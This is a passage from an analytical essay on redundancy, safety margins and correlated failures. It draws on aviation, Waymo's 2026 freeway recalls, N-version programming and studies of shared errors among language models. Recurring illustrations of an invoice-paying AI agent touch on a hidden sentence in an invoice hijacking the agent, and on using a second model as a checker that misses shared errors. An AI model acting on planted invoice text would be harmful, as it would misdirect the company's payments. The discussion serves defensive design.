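Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on how strong this effect is, and showed how much the model's results depend on it. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard has an independent chance of stopping an attack, two guards together are 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Five guards are then about 92% effective together, and adding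 more reduces their combined effectiveness only slowly.

Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can ensure nobody is ever alone at a critical post. He wanted data from exercises with mock attackers. The company could run a similar exercise by planting forged invoices and counting how many get past one, two and three clerks.

The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets had wanted to postpone the launch because of cold weather. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that each critical seal had a backup, but the cold had affected the backups too.

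Later work partly supports Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps adding guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the journal that had published Sagan, probably his own, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Sagan gives good reasons to test a safeguard for side effects before adding it, but he doesn't show that safeguards usually do more harm than good.

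### Independence on paper

Defenders of redundancy often point to aviation, where it seems to have worked extremely well. Downer agrees that redundancy is a useful engineering tool, but doubts that it can prove parts are as reliable as regulators require. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail at most once in a billion hours of use. No laboratory test can run long enough to show this, so manufacturers multiply the failure rates of redundant parts instead.

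But the parts may not fail independently, and tests of the parts together would also be too short to show whether they do. Engineers therefore rely largely on differences in design, and someone has to judge how much difference is enough. Downer reports that American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating the Boeing 747-400's redundant wiring but interpreted them differently, so Boeing had to redesign the wiring for the Europeans.

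A backup also depends on engineers correctly predicting how the main part will fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer. The plane had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would produce zero volts. This one produced a high voltage, which the computer misread. A company would make the same mistake if it assumed that a failing AI agent always reports low confidence, and so started the fallback only when confidence was low.

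New airliners still generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this mainly to experience, because the FAA has extensive records on earlier aircraft and requires new designs to resemble them closely. AI developers have no comparable record, and they often replace a model before anyone has used it for long. They would therefore rely more on redundancy calculations than aviation regulators do, with less experience to correct them. A company that can do a job with ordinary software it has used for ten years has a good reason to keep using it.

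### Accidents in which every part works

Redundancy protects against parts that fail, but some accidents happen without any part failing. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software took these to mean that the spacecraft had landed, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had not considered how they would interact, so a second copy of the software would also have shut down the engines.

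The same thing could happen to the invoice agent. Suppose the warehouse system marks goods as received when a lorry passes the gate, because the warehouse needs to know which lorries are on site, and the agent pays for goods once they are marked as received. If the warehouse then sends back a lorry full of broken tiles, the agent will still pay for them, even though both systems worked as designed.

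Dulac and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, while safety depends on how the components work together and on their surroundings. For example, an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a bad rule is unreliable but safe.

They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Better methods include replacing dangerous materials, removing unnecessary complexity and making mistakes physically difficult, for instance with plugs that fit only the right socket. Many of these methods simplify the system, so they avoid Perrow's problem that each new protection adds complexity.

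### Fewer permissions and looser connections

AI agents can easily become both complex and tightly coupled. Text that an agent reads can influence anything it has permission to do, so an agent with access to email and a bank account connects the two even if nobody intended that. Changes to a model can also interact, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. How tightly coupled an agent is depends more on how it is deployed. An agent that pays each invoice within seconds is tightly coupled to the bank, but one whose payments wait until 4 p.m. is much less so.

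The first recommendation is to give an agent few permissions, and above all to avoid dangerous combinations of them. For example, an agent that reads messages from strangers should not also be able to send money. Patil and colleagues' "damage confinement" follows this principle.

The second is to separate systems and restrict what passes between them. The invoice agent could work in three steps:

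1. The agent reads the invoice and fills in four fields: supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date.
2. Ordinary code rejects anything else, looks up the supplier's bank account in a register that the agent cannot change, and compares the amount with the purchase order.
3. The payment system receives the four fields and the account number, but never the text of the invoice.

A sentence hidden in an invoice could still make the agent enter the wrong amount, but it could not change the account or give the payment system an instruction.

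Perrow himself recognised a drawback of separation, which is that warnings spread less easily between loosely connected systems. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo warning about this, but it had not reached the other plants by the time of the accident. Similarly, five hundred companies with separate invoice agents might each have to discover the same fault themselves. They would do better to keep their agents' actions separate but share reports of faults.

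Small operating domains are the third recommendation. The company would add new languages or suppliers only once it understood how the agent handles them.

The last recommendation is not to use AI where failure would be intolerable. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow argued that society should abandon systems with catastrophic potential if nobody can divide them into independent modules, and he included existing nuclear power plants. According to Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, he was willing to accept some accidents in systems that can do less damage and keep improving them.

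### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karl Weick, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They argued that a well-run organisation can operate even a complex, tightly coupled system safely.

As Dulac and colleagues summarise these studies, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Anyone who sees a problem is responsible for it until it is solved or someone better able to solve it takes over. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and an officer oversees them. Sagan would worry that such overlap encourages shirking, but the high-reliability researchers saw it as a strength. They also found that these organisations learn from simulations and stories, because disasters would do too much harm to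 be a way of learning.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, restricts the handovers between them and spaces aircraft so that there is time to correct a mistake. The researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

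The criticism is largely convincing, but it creates a difficulty for Perrow's side too. If researchers call a system loosely coupled whenever it turns out to be safe, no safe system can count as evidence against him. A fair test would rate the coupling of many systems before comparing their accident rates. Also, people designed the airspace sectors, and controllers have to respect them every day, so loose coupling depends partly on the good organisation that La Porte and his colleagues describe.

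A company with an AI agent can copy some of the carrier crews' practices. For example, it could let any clerk stop the agent but only a manager restart it, much as a sailor on a carrier can abort a landing but not order one. But the company cannot copy the crews' nearly complete technical knowledge, because not even the model's developer fully understands how the model works. The company therefore needs loose connections more than the carriers did.

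### When the alternative is worse

Leaving AI out can also do harm, because the human process it would replace has its own faults. Suppose clerks get 15 invoices in 1,000 wrong and an AI agent gets only 10 wrong. If a wrong payment costs €400 and a clerk's work costs €4 per invoice, then 1,000 invoices cost €10,000 by hand and €4,000 with the agent, ignoring the agent's running costs. A company that pays 10,000 invoices a year would lose €60,000 a year by refusing the agent and make 50 more wrong payments. In a hospital, refusing a good system could lead to avoidable deaths.

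However, average costs leave out rare disasters. If the agent could also empty the company's €3 million account in one afternoon, a 2% chance of this each year would cancel the saving. The company could not afford a test that would distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance. But if the agent could pay only from a separate account holding €100,000, the chance of losing it all would have to reach 60% a year to cancel the saving, so the company could use the agent without knowing the exact risk.

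## Can a margin be sized for untested conditions?

A separate account holding €100,000 limits the company's loss whatever the agent does. Supporters of a measured buffer also want to estimate how often a system will fail, even in untested conditions. Statisticians know fairly precisely what testing and early use can show about that failure rate if the future resembles the past.

### What a clean record can support

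Suppose the invoice agent has made n payments without an error. The chance of such a clean record is again (1 − p)ⁿ, as in a staged release, but now the error rate p is unknown. At 95% confidence, statisticians reject any rate that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they cannot reject is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean payments, the company can claim an error rate of at most one in 1,000. To claim one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean payments, however good the agent is. The 3 rises to about 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

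Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the think tank RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Traffic in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

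Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost RAND's figure of 275 million, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. RAND's figure also applies only if no deaths occur in those miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58). Even the upper limit on its rate, 0.03 per million miles (7.8 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles), is about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

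The 271.3 million miles all come from five areas. In three of them, Waymo has had no crash of this severity, and the rule of three gives a separate limit for each.

| Area | Miles driven | Highest rate consistent with no such crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

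Local evidence alone is enough to show that Waymo does better than human drivers in Los Angeles and, narrowly, in Austin. Atlanta's record is equally clean but too short to show this on its own. To conclude that Waymo is just as safe there, one has to assume that driving in Atlanta resembles driving in the other cities.

No feasible amount of testing can show that the most demanding systems are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) found that a single machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure to support the FAA's standard of one failure in a billion hours. They concluded that other statistical methods did not solve the problem, because models that extrapolate from the bugs found so far also need far too much testing, and nobody can test long enough to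 show that several versions of a program fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t ÷ (t + s)

so a system has only an even chance of doubling its clean record. They also considered other evidence, such as good development methods and experience with similar products. It can add some confidence, but not enough to bridge a gap of several orders of magnitude.

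### When the future differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Suppose instead that a share s of next year's invoices will be of kinds the agent has never met, and that it might get all of them wrong. The limit on its overall error rate is then

(1 − s) × 3 ÷ n + s

With 3,000 clean payments and s = 1%, the limit is about 1.1%, eleven times what the rule of three gives. With 30,000 clean payments it is still about 1%, because more tests on familiar invoices provide no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

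A company can sometimes estimate s with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 30 invoice formats have each appeared once among 3,000 invoices, about 1% of the next invoices should have a new format. That estimate would be a sound basis for a margin as long as the company keeps buying from the same sort of supplier, but it would no longer apply if, for example, the company opened an office in Brazil.

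The number of different kinds of surprise matters, as well as how often surprises occur. Suppose two fleets of driverless cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers permanently fix each kind the first time they see it. Fleet A faces 10 kinds, each occurring once every 10 million miles. Fleet B faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles, A's engineers have almost certainly fixed all 10 kinds. B's engineers have fixed about 100 of the 10,000, so B still meets surprises almost as often as it did at the start.

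Fleet B's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from many kinds of events that are each extremely rare. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, warned in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that with a heavy tail, fixing problems one by one may stop producing much improvement while the cars are still not safe enough.

A confidence cut-off may not catch these surprises either. Varshney's warning about confidence on unfamiliar inputs is supported by experiments in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Ovadia and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on distorted ones, including blurred and noisy images. The confidence figures became less accurate as the distortion increased, with every method they tried. Correcting the figures on ordinary data, much as a company does when it sets a cut-off from past invoices,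 did not keep them accurate on distorted data.

Language models have made larger errors on questions beyond their ability. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked leading models of the time expert-level questions and how confident they were in each answer. Every model's calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, exceeded 70 percentage points. Newer models have done better, and the test exaggerates the usual problem because the organisers kept only questions that earlier models got wrong. But even a much smaller error could make a confidence cut-off fail. If 50 of the company's next 1,000 invoices have an unfamiliar format, and the agent reports 0.99 confidence on all 50 but gets 30% of them wrong, it will make 15 bad payments that the cut-off should have prevented.

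### Waymo's freeway suspension

Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that by the summer of 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. The cars were also failing in new ways. On 4 July at least two of them drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that a dozen or more got stuck in a cul-de-sac there after residents put up a device to slow traffic.

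In April an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo responded by excluding more weather conditions and roads from the cars' approved scope. This widened the safety margin after the condition had occurred.

The freeway failures were less surprising. When Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, one of its engineering directors pointed out that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573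 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car if it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The repair did not fix the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another change on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed by cones.

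On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department pointed to three cars that had entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that had tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

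Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over the closed lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy, and one over how its vehicles respond to police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

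Waymo had named the hazard before the launch and had encountered it in April and May, so the episode is weak evidence that nobody can foresee such conditions. It is better evidence that a developer can misjudge its own repairs. If there were no similar incidents between 25 June and 1 October, Waymo had gone 98 days without one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record would give it only an even chance of going another 98.

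In a second example, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that regulators are investigating further violations, most of them after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The crash statistics are a serious argument on the other side. The closed-lane incidents led to no collisions or injuries. Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars could not handle many of the difficult situations that human drivers meet. Its record also includes surprises as often as the cars actually met them, including those that a safety case based on a list of foreseen hazards would leave out.

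Independent support also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Eric Teoh, the lead author, and his colleagues state in *Rise of the machines* that the results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

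Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare its cars with human drivers there, so its comparison covers only surface streets and provides little evidence about freeways. The comparison also pools data from all software versions. A single version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury before the rule of three could show that it matched human drivers, and Waymo could change the software again before then.

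According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on freeways. To show that the cars enter at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any, and those closures would have to be as varied as the ones the cars will meet later.

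### Four ways to keep a number

Conservative Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe. Bishop and colleagues (2011) set out an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from the way engineers built a system, that it has no faults at all. The assessor need not say how the other 10% is distributed, because the calculation uses the least favourable possibility, a failure rate just above the one the assessor wants to rule out. If c is the initial confidence, then after n clean trials

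confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ c ÷ (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ)

With c = 0.9, about 750 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, compared with 3,000 trials under the rule of three.

The saving depends on whether the assessor can justify that 90%, which is hard for a large neural network. The formula also assumes that future cases resemble the trials. An assessor can subtract any doubt about this from their confidence in the trial result. If the company is 95% confident in the agent's error rate on domestic invoices and 90% confident that foreign ones are no harder, it can be at least 85% confident in the same rate for foreign invoices. Processing more domestic invoices can't raise this lower bound above 90%.

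Stress tests expose a system to harsher conditions than normal to find failures. In simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the Waymo system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests are useful for dangers that resemble past crashes. They depend on testers thinking of the right stresses, and on a system that copes with the harsh version of a condition also coping with the mild one. The flooded road and the police roadblock were not extreme versions of ordinary traffic, so a car could pass hundreds of crash simulations and still mishandle both.

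Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, does without probabilities. A planner starts with a best estimate ũ and asks how far the true value u could be from it before a plan breaks a stated requirement. For errors in proportion to the estimate, the planner considers every u for which

|u − ũ| ≤ αũ

The plan's robustness is the largest α for which even the worst case is acceptable, and the planner chooses the most robust plan.

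The invoice company could use info-gap analysis to choose between its confidence cut-offs. Suppose it can tolerate total costs of €10,000 per thousand invoices. At a cut-off of 0.99, the clerk's checks cost €1,200, which leaves enough for 22 wrong payments at €400 each. The company expects 2, so it stays within its limit even with eleven times the expected number (α = 10). At 0.999, the checks cost €2,400, which leaves enough for 19 wrong payments. The company expects only 1, so it stays within its limit even with nineteen times the expected number (α = 18). The 0.999 cut-off is therefore the better choice under info-gap analysis, although 0.99 has the lower expected cost.

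But the choice depends on how the company measures distance from the estimate. If it counts extra wrong payments instead of multiples, the 0.99 cut-off can tolerate 20 more than expected and the 0.999 cut-off only 18, so the preference reverses. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has also objected that the method searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. Info-gap analysis is good for comparing how much error two plans can tolerate, but it doesn't estimate how much error to expect.

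The last approach is to limit the size of a loss, as the separate bank account does, instead of estimating its probability. California's ban is another example, since a car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25. This approach assumes that people know where the large losses would come from and that the limit will hold. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if a police diversion leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

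Limits can also hurt business. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman, who expects the loss of freeways to hurt Waymo's airport business badly. Even so, when nobody can defend an estimate of the probability, a limit on the loss seems the best of the four, because its assumptions are the easiest to check.

### What would settle the dispute

Developers could test whether margins for untested conditions work by publishing them in advance. Before entering each new city or type of road, a developer of self-driving cars would state a 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous incidents, including an allowance for conditions it had not tried. If the method is sound, the actual rate should exceed the limit in about one entry in twenty. Four or more such failures in twenty would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and would be strong evidence that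 developers cannot yet size these margins. Because the same software drives every car, the entries would not be fully independent, so a fair test would need more than twenty.

Developers could also record whether each incident is of a new kind or a known one. If new kinds become rarer per million miles as a fleet gains experience, the fleet resembles fleet A, and a margin based on past experience is reasonable. If new kinds keep appearing at the same rate, it is closer to fleet B. Somebody would have to define "kind" beforehand, because a developer could otherwise count every closed lane as a new kind or every surprise as a known one.

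Both tests need data on miles driven and on dangerous incidents that did not end in a crash, such as the closed-lane incursions. US rules do not require companies to report their mileage, as IIHS points out, and Waymo is the only one that voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

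## How often do different AI models fail together?

A company that cannot estimate how often its AI agent will fail in untested conditions may buy a second model to check the first. How much this helps depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Engineers measured this for ordinary programs in the 1980s, and researchers have recently repeated the measurements with AI models.

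### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Early advocates expected this to produce very reliable software because they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

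Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from a reference program's.

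Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this happened 1,255 times. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment had used a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed far less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult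 inputs. The critics also said that they had obtained different results, but they had counted identical faults in the code and had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. The best evidence for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, one of the critics worked on it, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

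One of the criticisms matters more for the invoice company than it did for missile defence. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of an anti-missile system, but if two models read different amounts on an invoice, the company can send it to the clerk. The danger is that both models read the same wrong amount.

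Voting did help in the 1986 experiment. Single programs failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while groups of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once. (The 127 coincidences expected under independence, spread over 351 possible pairs of programs, come to 0.36 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.) So voting made the software about 17 times as reliable, but an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted 700 times. Knight and Leveson warned against counting on extra versions for extreme reliability, but they did not claim that extra versions were useless.

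### The same experiment with AI agents

Hiring 27 programmers to write the same program is expensive, but AI agents can write many versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and asked for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The study then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

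Again the programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is well below the ratio of about 10 in 1986, but it understates the overlap because one very unreliable program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without that program, only about 30 coincidences would be expected, but the remaining programs still failed together on at least 419 inputs.

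Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be very large, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the two outer points.

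Changing the language or the agent did little to prevent this mistake. Of the pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agents (55%) and 34 of the 52 written by the same agent (65%).

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs. A group failed on an input if at least two of its three programs did.

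| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% (27) | 68% (11,844) |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the average number of failures to about a third. If the models had failed independently, a group of three would have had about 0.3 failures per million, by the same calculation as for the 1986 programs. The actual figure was 131, more than 400 times as high.

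Of the 11,844 groups without a failure, 10,296 could not have failed, because at least two of their three programs never failed on their own. Voting removed every failure in the other 1,548, which make up 22% of the 7,000 groups with two or three faulty programs.

Much of the threefold improvement also comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, the average for single programs falls from 387 to 173, not far above the 131 for groups of three, even though some of those groups include the bad program. Voting protected well against accidentally picking a terrible program, which a buyer could easily have done because all 48 had passed the same kind of acceptance test. It protected much less against the mistake that many programs shared.

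The experiment covers one specification with some notoriously difficult geometry, and the researchers generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. Other tasks could give better or worse results. One of the five agents, OpenAI's Codex, produced no faulty programs among the 11 that passed the acceptance test, so a buyer who happened to choose it would not have needed voting.

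### Shared wrong answers

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, it compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

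These percentages show how often two models agree once both are wrong. To find out how many errors would get past a second model, the company also needs to know how often both are wrong:

undetected errors = e × m × s

Here e is the first model's error rate, m is the share of its errors on which the second model is also wrong, and s is the share of those on which both give the same wrong answer. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, the second model is also wrong on 30% of those, and both give the same wrong answer on 60% of the invoices they both get wrong, then 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18% of invoices go through with an undetected error. The second model catches 82% of the errors, which is useful, but a company that assumed that the models' errors were independent and that the second model had a 1% error rate would have expected to catch at least 99%.

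The same problem affects companies that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger when the two models came from the same provider.

Taking the majority answer from many models may not improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to a shared wrong answer.

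### What ten copies are worth

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up a small market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of independent items, the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

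The market was right on 66% to 70% of questions with 5 to 40 copies of the same model, no better than the 70% that a single copy got right working alone. Mixing different model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which would make ten forecasters about as informative as 2.2 independent ones.

A correlation is easier to interpret as a share of errors. If two models have the same error rate q and their errors have a correlation of r, then

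share of one model's errors that the other also makes = q + r(1 − q)

At an error rate of 30%, roughly that of the single copy, another copy would repeat 79% of the errors, a model from a different family would repeat 58%, and an independent model would repeat 30%. In this experiment, a different model was clearly better than another copy, but the share of errors it repeated was closer to a copy's than to an independent model's.

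Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. Preference optimisation also makes models more useful, so a buyer can't easily avoid it.

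The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably exaggerates how often models share mistakes. Each trial had only 50 questions, and most of the models were small. But other studies, with different tasks and models, also found that models fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten models that judged other models' answers, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates.

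| Source | What it combined | Worth, in independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 forecasters from different model families | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from different small models | 1.7 |
| *Nine Judges* | 9 different models | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 different models | 3.5 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compares two models that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Here too, using a different model helped somewhat.

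### Do better models fail together more often?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may overlap more. Kim and colleagues found that when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their wrong answers more often, by about 5 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13 on HELM. Coming from the same company added about 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM.

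Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in financial trading in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, as well as in recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the price gap and removed that response from the trades. They then measured how similar what was left was for each of the 21 pairs of models.

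The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more strongly their remaining behaviour was correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but this result is weak because only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared one, and Kim and colleagues did find a provider effect with far more models. The evidence for the link with capability is also weaker than 21 pairs suggests, since each model appears in six of them. That link may also arise because weaker models behave more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

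Ross and colleagues use their measurements to show that averaging more models reduces variation only up to a point. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, r the average correlation between models and N the number of models, then

variance of the average = (1 − r)σ² ÷ N + rσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not, so the total cannot fall below rσ². In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and this lower limit was 0.010, which implies a correlation r of nearly 0.5.

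| Models averaged | Variance with this correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

Adding a second model brings half of the possible improvement, while adding a ninth would bring almost none.

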